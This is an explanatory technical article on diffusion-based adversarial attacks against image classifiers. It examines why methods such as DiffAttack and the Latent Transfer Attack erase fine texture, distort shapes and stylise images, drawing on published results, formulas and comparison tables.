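# Visual quality loss in diffusion-based adversarial attacks: erased fine detail, stylisation and distorted shape

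## How diffusion-based attacks work and what they promise to preserve

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, gives a probability to every label on a fixed list, and outputs the most probable one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier labels it wrongly while a person would still label it correctly. Researchers build such examples to find where classifiers fail, since an attacker could use the same weaknesses against, for example, a self-driving car.

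The classic adversarial example is a photograph with a thin layer of calculated noise added. Diffusion-based attacks, which date from 2023, instead convert the photograph into an image generator's compressed code, change the code until a classifier gives a wrong label, and turn the code back into a picture. The new picture is supposed to look natural, but often fine texture is missing, objects have changed shape, or surfaces look painted. These flaws arise because the newer attacks dropped the older guarantee that pixels would change only slightly.

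### The limit on each pixel

Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $J = -\log p(y \mid x)$ for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. An attack leaves the parameters $\theta$ alone and changes the picture so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

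$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction that increases the loss. The method moves every value in that direction by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In one test, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the best-known example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the classifier labels a panda "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice.

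No value changes by more than $\epsilon$, so $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Later pixel attacks take many small steps instead of one but keep the same kind of limit. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), whose method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition, reports that the organisers set the limit between 4 and 16 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after each pixel has changed by a few units, so nobody has to check what the altered picture shows.

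An attacker needs access to the classifier's internals to compute the gradient. An attacker without that access can make the example on another classifier, the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the victim, the classifier being targeted. Transferability is how often an example made on a surrogate also fools other classifiers.

### Dropping the limit

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, argued that the pixel limit leaves out some of what an attacker can do. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also make a new one, perhaps smaller or in a different font. A photograph of the new sign need not closely match the pixels of any existing photograph, and the sign is dangerous as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

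They called such inputs unrestricted adversarial examples. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label, $o(x)$ the label that people would give, and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of pictures that look realistic to people. An unrestricted example is any picture in $\mathcal{O}$ with $o(x) \neq f(x)$. The older definition also requires the picture to lie within $\epsilon$ of a test picture that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. The examples that meet the older definition are therefore a proper subset of the unrestricted ones.

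Without the limit, somebody has to check the label. Song and colleagues generated pictures from scratch with a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures) and paid crowd workers to label them. Five workers labelled each picture, with the option to say it belonged to no class, and the majority vote counted as the true label. In their main test, on handwritten digits, every generated picture fooled the classifier by construction, and it counted as a success only if the workers recognised the intended digit.

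The success rates were 86.6% and 88.8% against two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that limits the effect of small pixel changes. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the proofs cap the success of any attack at 35.0% and 5.8%. The workers accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures of the digit 1, and badly drawn pictures counted as failed attacks.

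The diffusion-based attacks have no pixel limit either, but they are meant to preserve more than the image's label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* and described it as the first attack to use a diffusion model. They wanted changes that a viewer would not notice. They objected that pixel attacks leave easily visible noise, and that pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look.

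That is stricter than the 2018 standard. A stop sign in a new font is a valid unrestricted example, but the change is visible. Similarly, an attack that removes the texture of a dog's fur may still be valid because the result still counts as a dog, but it has not preserved the dog's appearance as promised.

In the 2025 journal version, Chen and colleagues compare DiffAttack with three pixel attacks on the old measure, the largest change to any colour value. On one sample photograph, the pixel attacks change no value by more than 0.063 of the full colour range (16 out of 255). DiffAttack changes at least one value by 0.84, and whether a viewer notices depends on how the diffusion model has altered the picture.

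### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

DiffAttack runs on Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder shrinks a picture to a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 28 by 28. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder to produce pictures that look right to a person, which is less strict than matching every pixel. By design, the latent leaves out high-frequency detail (variation between neighbouring pixels) that they regarded as imperceptible, so a photograph may lose some detail before the attack begins.

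The generator itself works on latents. Training starts from the clean latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, here no longer the pixel limit:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the last latent is almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in a latent, given that latent and its step number. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the resulting latent.

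Early diffusion models added a little fresh randomness at every step and could need a thousand steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the randomness and made generation 10 to 50 times faster. Their method, DDIM for short, first estimates the clean latent from the noisy one:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

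It then puts back a smaller share of the same predicted noise:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

The same starting noise now always leads to the same picture.

A text prompt enters through cross-attention, layers of the network that weigh the words of the prompt separately for each position in the latent. To strengthen the prompt's effect, most systems use a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program combines the two:

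$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

At $w = 0$ the prompt has no influence. At $w = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values push the picture further towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans say this trades diversity for sample quality. The name distinguishes the method from the earlier classifier guidance, which steers generation with the gradient of a separately trained classifier. Some attacks have returned to classifier guidance.

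### Running the denoising backwards

A generator starts from noise, but an attacker who wants to alter a given photograph needs the noisy latent that would lead to that photograph. DDIM inversion supplies one. Because the denoising steps contain no randomness, the program can run them in the other direction, from the clean latent towards noise:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

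$\hat z_0$ is again the estimate of the clean latent made from $z_t$. The inversion depth is the number of steps in this direction before the attack edits anything.

The reversal is only approximate. Exactly undoing the step from $z_{t+1}$ down to $z_t$ requires the noise that the network predicts at $z_{t+1}$, but $z_{t+1}$ is not yet known, so the formula uses the prediction at $z_t$ instead. When the steps are close together, the two predictions nearly agree, and Song, Meng and Ermon reported reconstructions with very low error. Attacks usually take few, widely spaced steps to save time, which makes the approximation less accurate. According to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), no method yet accurately recovers these latents from a given image.

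The reconstruction baseline is the image that results from encoding, inverting and decoding a photograph without an attack. It already differs somewhat from the photograph, so a fair account of an attack's damage has to separate this difference from the changes the attack adds.

### The DiffAttack loop

Chen and colleagues treat an attack as a special kind of image editing. Their procedure runs as follows.

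1. Resize the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and encode it.
2. Divide the whole path from noise to picture into 20 DDIM steps. Invert the latent through the 5 steps nearest the clean picture, with guidance at 0.
3. Denoise the latent through the same 5 steps, with the name of the correct class as the prompt and guidance at 2.5, and decode it.
4. Give the picture to the surrogate and compute its cross-entropy loss for the correct label.
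5. Follow the gradient of that loss back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the noisy latent, and change the latent so that the loss rises.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 30 iterations in all.

The guidance used to turn the photograph into a latent differs from the guidance used to turn the latent back into an image, so an unedited latent would not reproduce the original. Before the attack starts, the program therefore tunes the embedding of the empty prompt until the unedited latent reconstructs the photograph well.

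In symbols, with $G$ for the surrogate and $\mathcal{D}$ for the decoder, the core of the attack is

$$\min_{z_t}\; -J(x', y; G), \qquad x' = \mathcal{D}\bigl(\mathrm{Denoise} \circ \cdots \circ \mathrm{Denoise}(z_t)\bigr)$$

The full objective adds two terms that use the network's attention layers, one to improve transferability and one to preserve the picture's layout. The weights are 10 for the classification term, 10,000 for transferability and 100 for layout. These weights are a poor guide to the terms' relative importance because the terms have different scales.

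The core objective does not cover how the picture looks, so Chen and colleagues relied mainly on the diffusion model for that. The model is trained to produce natural-looking pictures, and its denoising steps tend to remove the high-frequency noise that makes pixel attacks detectable. This is a reasonable argument that the attack will avoid visible noise, but a weaker one that the picture will stay the same. A denoiser that removes fine noise could also remove fine texture, and a picture can look natural without matching the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, calling some change to the content's structure unavoidable and warning that an uncontrolled attack could lose most of what the original showed.

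Besides the layout term, the main control is the inversion depth. Diffusion models tend to settle the coarse layout in the early denoising steps and fine detail in the later ones, so DiffAttack mostly preserves the layout by inverting only the last 5 steps. A deeper inversion gives the attack more room to change the image, but the change then passes through more denoising steps and can distort the picture badly. A shallower inversion keeps the latent so close to the photograph that the attack has little room to change the image.

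They also tried changing the prompt instead of the latent, as many image editors do. Both attacks worked about equally well on the surrogate classifier, Inception-v3, leaving it with 13.4% accuracy for the prompt and 13.9% for the latent. They differed more on other classifiers, with ResNet-50 still labelling 79.6% of the pictures correctly after the prompt attack and 59.5% after the latent attack. The prompt attack gave more realistic pictures by their measurements, but they chose the latent because it transferred better.

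DiffAttack's results were strong for 2023. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it cut the average accuracy of ten other classifiers from about 89% to 39.2%, while the best pixel attack in the comparison cut it to 40.9%. DiffAttack also had the better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), at 62.6 against 79.8. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. The clean pictures scored 57.8.

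Other attacks have since reduced accuracy further than DiffAttack. In tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, the strongest surrogate-based attack, APA-GC, reduced average accuracy to 17.7%, compared with 39.4% for DiffAttack, but its FID was worse (72.0 against 65.4). Their own attack, which uses the victim's output probabilities instead of a surrogate, reduced average accuracy to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6. It needed up to 720 queries to the victim per picture.

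### The test pictures

Both of these papers use the ImageNet-Compatible set, 1,000 pictures of 299 by 299 pixels from the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. These pictures were the development set, and a secret set of 5,000 decided the competition. Most of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, but the 1,000 pictures don't come from it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a trained classifier and then checked the labels by hand. Chen, Cheng and colleagues mistakenly describe the set as ImageNet validation images.

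The set has drawbacks for a study of image damage. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted examples on human viewers, rejects it partly because some of its pictures have watermarks or already look edited. Another objection is that an attack should not get credit for pictures that the victim already mislabels. This matters here because Mixer-L, one of the victims in the DiffAttack tests, labels only 76.5% of the clean pictures correctly. Every picture in the set has also been forced to the same width and height. DiffAttack then shrinks the pictures further, to about 56% of their pixels, because Stable Diffusion cannot handle the original size. Any comparison with the resized picture misses the detail lost at that stage.

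### Attacks with and without an original

DiffAttack, ACA and APA all edit an existing photograph. ACA, like DiffAttack, optimises the latent. APA, which has a version called APA-GC, combines gradients from several diffusion steps. An edited picture can be compared with its original and a reconstruction baseline to measure what was lost.

A different family of attacks steers the denoising with classifier gradients. These attacks make a single pass and adjust the latent at each step, whereas DiffAttack optimises one noisy latent over many complete passes. At each step, the program estimates the clean picture from the current latent, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on that estimate, and shifts the next latent in the direction that favours a wrong label. Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe AdvDiff as an attack of this kind. If the pass starts from random noise, there is no original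 to compare the output with. Some methods combine the two approaches by steering a pass that reconstructs a given photograph, so their output can be compared with that photograph.

The remaining family of attacks synthesises a picture from a class label. NatADiff, an attack of 2026, starts from noise with a prompt that names both the true class and a chosen wrong one. Song, Kushman and colleagues had earlier generated digits from class labels without diffusion. A synthesised dog may have strangely smooth fur, but there is no original photograph to show how much texture the fur should have. Researchers have to judge each picture without a reference, or compare the whole set with a set of real photographs.

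The damage is easier to identify when the original image is available for comparison. Fine detail can disappear or change. Even the comparatively gentle attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues alters the texture of a licence plate. Shapes can also warp. In the same comparison, APA keeps the layout of a scene but distorts a brick wall. The generator can also restyle a surface or invent content. APA leaves scribble-like patterns on a racetrack, and ACA adds an aircraft that was not in the photograph.

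## How fur and surface texture disappear

A diffusion-based attack can lose texture at two points. Turning a photograph into a latent and back removes some detail even without an attack, and the attack's edits may remove more. You can't tell from the finished picture alone how much of the loss came from each.

Fur is hard to preserve at both points. At the image sizes these attacks use, a hair may be only a pixel or two wide. Neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and the area around one hair is not enough to predict exactly where the next one lies.

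### What the autoencoder discards

Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 150,528 values. Its latent has four channels at each of 28 by 28 positions, or 3,136 values, which is 48 times fewer.

The encoder reduces a 32-by-32-pixel patch of dog fur from 3,072 colour values to 64 numbers. That is enough to record that the hair is short, brown and lying in a certain direction, but probably not the position of each hair. The decoder has to fill in the rest from what it learned about fur in general.

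Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders*, a page of test results, measures the loss. On 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, at 256 by 256 pixels, the original autoencoder reached an average PSNR of 23.4 decibels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithmic measure of the squared difference between two pictures' pixels, and higher is better. A score of 23.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 on the colour scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, pixel attacks in the 2017 competition could change any value by at most 16.

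The result varies a lot from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 3.8 decibels on COCO. The average rises to 26.0 decibels on 10,000 pictures from a collection selected for visual appeal. Pictures of furry animals may well be among the worse results, but Stability AI gives no breakdown by subject.

Stability AI also retrained the decoder with more weight on squared pixel error. The average on COCO rose to 24.5 decibels, and the pictures came out "smoother". Smoothing can reduce squared error because a sharp hair drawn in slightly the wrong place adds error twice, once where the decoder drew it and once where it should have been. A plain brown surface has a lower squared error than misplaced hairs, although it looks less like fur.

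Retraining the decoder cannot bring back the original hairs, because the latent stays the same. *oboro* (2025), a report on a text-to-image model, similarly states that no later denoising step can recover fine detail that the encoder has dropped.

The best evidence that the size of the latent causes the loss comes from Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, a paper on Meta's image generator. They trained several autoencoders that differed only in the number of channels. PSNR on ImageNet pictures rose from 28.64 decibels with 4 channels to 30.95 with 8 and 34.00 with 16. They describe the 4-channel design as "unable to reconstruct fine details" and found the problem most noticeable in small objects.

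Many newer generators therefore use larger latents. *LoopVAE* (2026) tested the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which both have 16 channels, and the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) covers designs with both more and less compression. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) measured 25.98 decibels for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The tests differ in pictures and training, so small gaps in the table mean little.

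| Autoencoder | Picture values per latent number | PSNR (decibels) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-AE (Sana) | 96 | 24.82 | *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48 | 25.98 | Shaar and colleagues |
| Emu test version, 4 channels | 48 | 28.64 | Dai and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12 | 31.29 | *LoopVAE* |
| FLUX | 12 | 32.80 | *LoopVAE* |
| Emu test version, 16 channels | 12 | 34.00 | Dai and colleagues |
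| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, 128 channels | 6 | 35.90 | *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* |

Both DiffAttack and the Latent Transfer Attack use a 4-channel autoencoder. *TOC-SR* (2026) calls the 4-channel latent "a strong information bottleneck" for enlarging pictures and restoring their detail, and replaces it with a 16-channel one. Some of the texture loss in attacked pictures therefore comes from the limitations of an older image generator, not from fooling a classifier.

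### Inversion error and its repair

DiffAttack also has to invert the latent towards noise and denoise it again. Each inversion step adds a small error. In *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) found that the accumulated error is negligible when no prompt guides the model, but that the reconstruction fails with a prompt and strong guidance.

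At Stable Diffusion's default strength, $w = 7.5$, guidance multiplies any error in the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, so the next step starts from an inaccurate latent. *Effective Real Image Editing with Accelerated Iterative Diffusion Inversion* (2023) reports that this kind of inversion often fails to reconstruct a photograph even without any edits.

Using the same strong guidance during inversion does not solve the problem. Mokady and colleagues saw artefacts when they tried it, and the resulting noise could differ statistically from the noise the model normally starts from, which makes the picture harder to edit.

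The repair, null-text inversion, leaves the model and the prompt unchanged and adjusts only the empty prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

1. Invert the latent with $w = 1$, which gives a rough but usable path to noise, and store every latent $z^*_t$ along the way.
2. Start from the noisy end and take one denoising step with $w = 7.5$. Adjust the empty prompt's embedding $\varnothing_t$ until the step lands as close as possible to the stored latent.
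3. Take the next step from the latent actually reached, $\bar z_{t-1}$, and adjust a new embedding for that step. Continue to the clean end.

The quantity to minimise at each step is

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \bigl\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C) \bigr\|_2^2$$

where $C$ is the embedding of the real prompt. A separate embedding for each step gave much better reconstructions than one embedding for all of them.

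This procedure targets the encoded latent, not the photograph. In the example, a perfect repair would restore the fur patch's 64 latent numbers but not its 3,072 colour values. Mokady and colleagues therefore plotted their results beside the plain autoencoder's reconstruction.

The repair is also slow. *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025) says that methods with an optimisation stage typically need several minutes per picture. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023), the earlier version of this conference paper, replaces the tuned embedding with the embedding of the prompt itself. The two noise predictions are then identical, so guidance has no difference to amplify.

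DiffAttack uses the slower repair, but in milder conditions, with guidance at 2.5 and only five steps. When Chen and colleagues added the repair to an otherwise complete attack, the FID improved from 63.5 to 62.3. Clean pictures scored 57.8, so the repair closed about a fifth of the gap between attacked and clean pictures.

Lowering the guidance would reduce the error at its source, but Chen and colleagues found that stronger guidance made the attack transfer better, although it also made the images worse. They chose a guidance scale of 2.5 because attack success rose sharply between 1.0 and 2.5 while the FID hardly changed.

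### What a reconstruction baseline reveals

Comparing an attacked image with the original photograph measures reconstruction errors and the attack's own damage together. A reconstruction baseline can separate the two if it includes every step the attack uses, which for DiffAttack means encoding, inversion, denoising with guidance and decoding.

Chen and colleagues report no such baseline scores. They calculated their FID for clean pictures on untouched photographs. They also report LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures, with 0 meaning no difference, but they give it only for attacked pictures compared with their originals. DiffAttack scored 0.137 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

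Shaar and colleagues give a baseline, but only for encoding and decoding. They also ran DiffAttack on the same pictures, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the results can be compared. The SSIM scores in the table measure similarity in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and 1 means no difference.

| Pictures | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 25.98 | 0.843 | 0.118 | 34.57 |
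| DiffAttack | 23.31 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 48.96 |

The baseline already accounts for almost all of DiffAttack's LPIPS distance from the photographs. Inversion, guidance and the attack together account for only 0.006 of the 0.124. The attack may account for more of the loss on the other measures. The drop in PSNR means the squared error is about 1.85 times as large, and the fall in SSIM suggests that some local patterns changed too.

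The comparison is rough, because DiffAttack normally works at 224 by 224 pixels and the baseline at 256 by 256, and averages over whole pictures could hide a badly damaged patch of fur. Still, it suggests that the autoencoder, rather than the attack, could be responsible for much of the texture missing from a DiffAttack picture.

The baseline pictures also fooled the classifiers 10.2% of the time, which matters for the interpretation of success rates.

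### Why an attack might target texture

An attack changes the image features that most affect the surrogate model's output. If the surrogate classifies dogs largely by their fur, changing the fur is an efficient way to make it misclassify them.

The classic evidence that classifiers depend on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018). The study used pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 78% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, compared with about 4% of people's.

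Newer models favour shape more. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported one that chose the shape in about 87% of such conflicts. Burgert et al. (2025) dispute the original conclusion even for the older networks. They removed shape, texture and colour cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. A tuft or an edge in the fur might count as local shape, so these networks could still be sensitive to changes in a dog's coat.

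Chen and colleagues report higher (worse) LPIPS scores for DiffAttack when the surrogate is a vision transformer (0.152 with ViT-B and 0.146 with DeiT-B) than when it is a convolutional network (0.137 with ResNet-50 and 0.126 with Inception-v3). Vision transformers usually rely less on texture, so they might be expected to produce less damage if reliance on texture explained it. This is a weak test because LPIPS also responds to changes in shape and colour. No paper in this group has measured fur damage against a surrogate's reliance on texture, so the link between the two remains a conjecture.

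### One patch of fur through the attack

By the time DiffAttack starts to edit, the fur patch consists of 64 numbers in a partly noisy latent. The program has to translate the surrogate's gradient, which applies to pixels, into changes to those numbers. Write $z$ for the noisy latent and $x'$ for the picture that results from denoising and decoding it. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z J = \left(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} J, \qquad \delta x' \approx \frac{\partial x'}{\partial z}\,\delta z$$

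The left-hand formula sums the gradient over every pixel that a latent value affects. A pixel attack can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, but a latent attack can do so only if some change to the latent makes the decoder produce that pattern. Otherwise, the two pixels' contributions to the sum largely cancel.

Under the right-hand formula, small edits to the latent's 3,136 numbers can change the picture in at most 3,136 independent directions out of 150,528, or about 2%. Each latent position corresponds to an 8-by-8-pixel block, and the networks also mix information between positions, so a change tends to affect a whole tuft of fur, or a larger area, at once.

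These limits follow from the arithmetic and the design of the networks, but they do not prove that the change will be smooth. A decoder can draw fine stripes from a few numbers, and a small edit might replace one fine texture with another.

DiffAttack makes modest edits to the latent. It uses the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which normally changes each number in the latent by at most about 0.01 per iteration, or about 0.3 over 30 iterations. By comparison, a typical number in a Stable Diffusion latent has a size of about 1.

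Next, the edited latent passes through five denoising steps. Training teaches the denoising network to predict noise with the smallest possible squared error. The best prediction under that rule is an average over all the possibilities, so the network's estimate of the clean latent is approximately

$$\hat z_0 \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,z_0 \mid z_t\,]$$

If many arrangements of hair are consistent with the noisy latent, their average is smoother than any one of them. In the same way, averaging many photographs of different dogs leaves no distinct hairs.

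A plain reconstruction loses less fur texture because an accurately inverted latent contains the specific values needed to reproduce the original fur. An edit changes those values. The network may then remove part of the edit as noise, and may also remove some of the fur's own variation, because nothing in the latent distinguishes the two.

Chen and colleagues say that denoising removes visible high-frequency noise, and one of their tests supports this. They ran pictures through DiffPure, a defence that adds some noise to a finished picture and then denoises it, before Inception-v3 classified them. Accuracy rose by 52.4 percentage points for pictures made with a pixel attack called DI-FGSM, so denoising had removed much of what fooled the classifier. For DiffAttack's pictures, accuracy rose by 13.9 points.

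That test measured the removal of adversarial noise. No comparable test has measured whether the same denoising removes natural fur, and this is the least certain part of the explanation.

The decoder draws the patch, the surrogate classifies the picture, and the cycle repeats. One term in DiffAttack's objective preserves the layout by comparing attention maps, but no term compares the hairs. The objective favours any change that hurts the classification, so the optimiser may keep a smoother coat if it makes "dog" less probable, or a coarser or differently patterned coat for the same reason.

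### Spreading the prompt's attention

DiffAttack has another term that acts on the object directly. When the prompt contains the word "dog", the cross-attention layers produce a map showing how strongly the word influences each position in the latent. The values are usually high on the dog and low elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues average these maps over all the denoising steps and then minimise the variance of the average:

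$$\min_{z_t}\; \mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\mathrm{Average}\bigl(\mathrm{Cross}(z_t, t, C)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The variance is zero when the word influences every position equally, so the map no longer separates the dog from the grass behind it. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second image recogniser because it learned this connection between words and images from a huge number of captioned pictures. They expected a latent that confuses it to confuse other classifiers too.

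The published tests show that this term has only a small effect of any kind. It could contribute to the loss of fur, because the model may be less likely to draw dog hair on the dog's flank if the word "dog" has less influence there.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other classifiers' average accuracy was 70.0% when the attack used neither the prompt nor this term. Adding the prompt lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the term lowered it by another 1.1 percentage points, to 65.4%. The term also slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate itself, where accuracy rose from 10.9% to 13.9%.

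The FID worsened from 61.6 to 62.3. This small change gives little reason to think the term is a major cause of damage, though FID compares whole sets of pictures and could miss a loss confined to animals' fur. Chen and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would compare the same fur with and without the term.

### Editing the autoencoder's latent alone

Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) encodes a picture with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, edits the latent, and decodes it, with no inversion, denoising or prompt. Their experiments therefore help show what latent editing does without diffusion.

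The attack adjusts the latent $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[J\bigl(t(\mathcal{D}(z)), y\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max\bigl(|x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\, 0\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation, not a diffusion step. At each iteration, the program resizes and crops the decoded picture in four random ways and averages the surrogate's loss over the results, so that the attack will survive ordinary image processing. The second part penalises pixel changes larger than $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0 to 255 scale. The program runs 150 iterations and, after every tenth, slightly blurs the accumulated change to the latent.

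The penalty discourages large changes but does not forbid them. If every pixel stayed within 16 of its original value, a picture would have a PSNR of at least 24.0 decibels. LTA's pictures average 22.26, which means many pixels must exceed that limit. The autoencoder alone causes a typical error of about 13.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, an average of 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. The higher success rate came with lower image quality, as a test of the attack's components shows.

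| Version of the attack | Success rate | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.843 | 0.118 |
| Latent editing alone | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.614 | 0.369 |
| Latent editing with blurring | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.767 | 0.204 |
| Latent editing with random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.589 | 0.387 |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 |

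Judging by the baseline, most of the damage in this case comes from the attack. Latent editing alone roughly triples the autoencoder's LPIPS distance, and even the full version doubles it.

The blurring result is also relevant to the fur patch. Blurring removes differences between neighbouring latent positions, and it cut the success rate by almost 15 points. When Shaar and colleagues varied the width of the blur in the full attack, success fell from 97.8% at the narrowest setting they mention to 82.3% at the widest, while quality improved. Fine variation in the latent must therefore help fool the classifiers.

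LTA blurs only the change, $z - z_0$, where $z_0$ is the original latent, then adds the result back to $z_0$, so the original fur's 64 numbers are not blurred. A diffusion model denoises the fur and the edit together. This difference may be why LTA's blurring improves the match with the original while DiffAttack's denoising could harm it, although nobody has compared the two on the same texture.

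### What the frequency analysis measures

To see what kind of change LTA makes, Shaar and colleagues also subtracted the original from the attacked version for 100 pictures. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into patterns of different fineness, and averaged the strength of the change at each frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in colour or brightness.

LTA's changes were much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of the attacks it was compared with. Maps of the changes also showed that LTA altered mainly the object, whereas pixel attacks spread a fine pattern over the whole picture. These results are direct evidence that latent edits tend to produce broad, smooth changes.

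A low-frequency difference between the original and attacked pictures suggests that LTA shifted the shading or colour and left much of the fine pattern in place, so it is not evidence that LTA erases fur. If an attack replaced a hairy patch with a smooth one of the same average colour, the difference would consist of the missing hairs and show up at high frequencies. Subtracting the pictures also captures the autoencoder's errors, so some of the remaining high-frequency difference was there before the attack.

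To measure erased texture, a researcher would need to compare the high-frequency content of the same fur in the photograph, the reconstruction baseline and the attacked picture. Any drop from the photograph to the baseline would come from the autoencoder, and any further drop would come from the attack. The published analysis compares only the photograph and the attacked picture.

A smooth latent may not produce a smooth picture. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) studied a different kind of attack, which tests whether a given picture was in a model's training data. Smoothing high-frequency components helps such attacks on diffusion models that work on pixels, but it made them worse on Stable Diffusion. The paper attributes this to the encoder changing the frequency structure. Blurring a latent, or removing noise from it, may therefore affect the picture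 in ways that an ordinary blur would not.

Smooth changes can still be easy to see. In a study with eight participants, Shaar and colleagues found that people took LTA's images for originals only 19.0% of the time, about as often as images from one of the pixel attacks.

### Reports of lost detail

None of the attack papers discussed here explicitly reports that an attack erased an animal's fur. The clearest admission of lost detail concerns lettering. Chen and colleagues tried to limit DiffAttack's changes with a mask that covers the object named in the prompt. For an image of a hot air balloon with writing on its skin, they report that the mask "can better preserve words", so the attack without the mask had evidently damaged them.

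The mask $M$ combines the attacked picture $x'$ with the photograph $x$:

$$x' \times M + x \times (1 - M)$$

Wherever the mask is below 1, some of the original photograph returns. Those pixels bypass both the attack and the autoencoder, so we can't tell from this example which one damaged the writing. The gentlest version of the mask improved the FID from 62.3 to 58.8, close to the score of clean pictures. It also raised the other classifiers' average accuracy from 65.4% to 76.5%, which made the attack much less effective.

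Chen and colleagues also describe pictures made with and without the term that preserves layout, and say that the term "can ensure better texture". This implies that the texture was worse without it, but they offer only example pictures and an FID score, with no separate measurement of texture.

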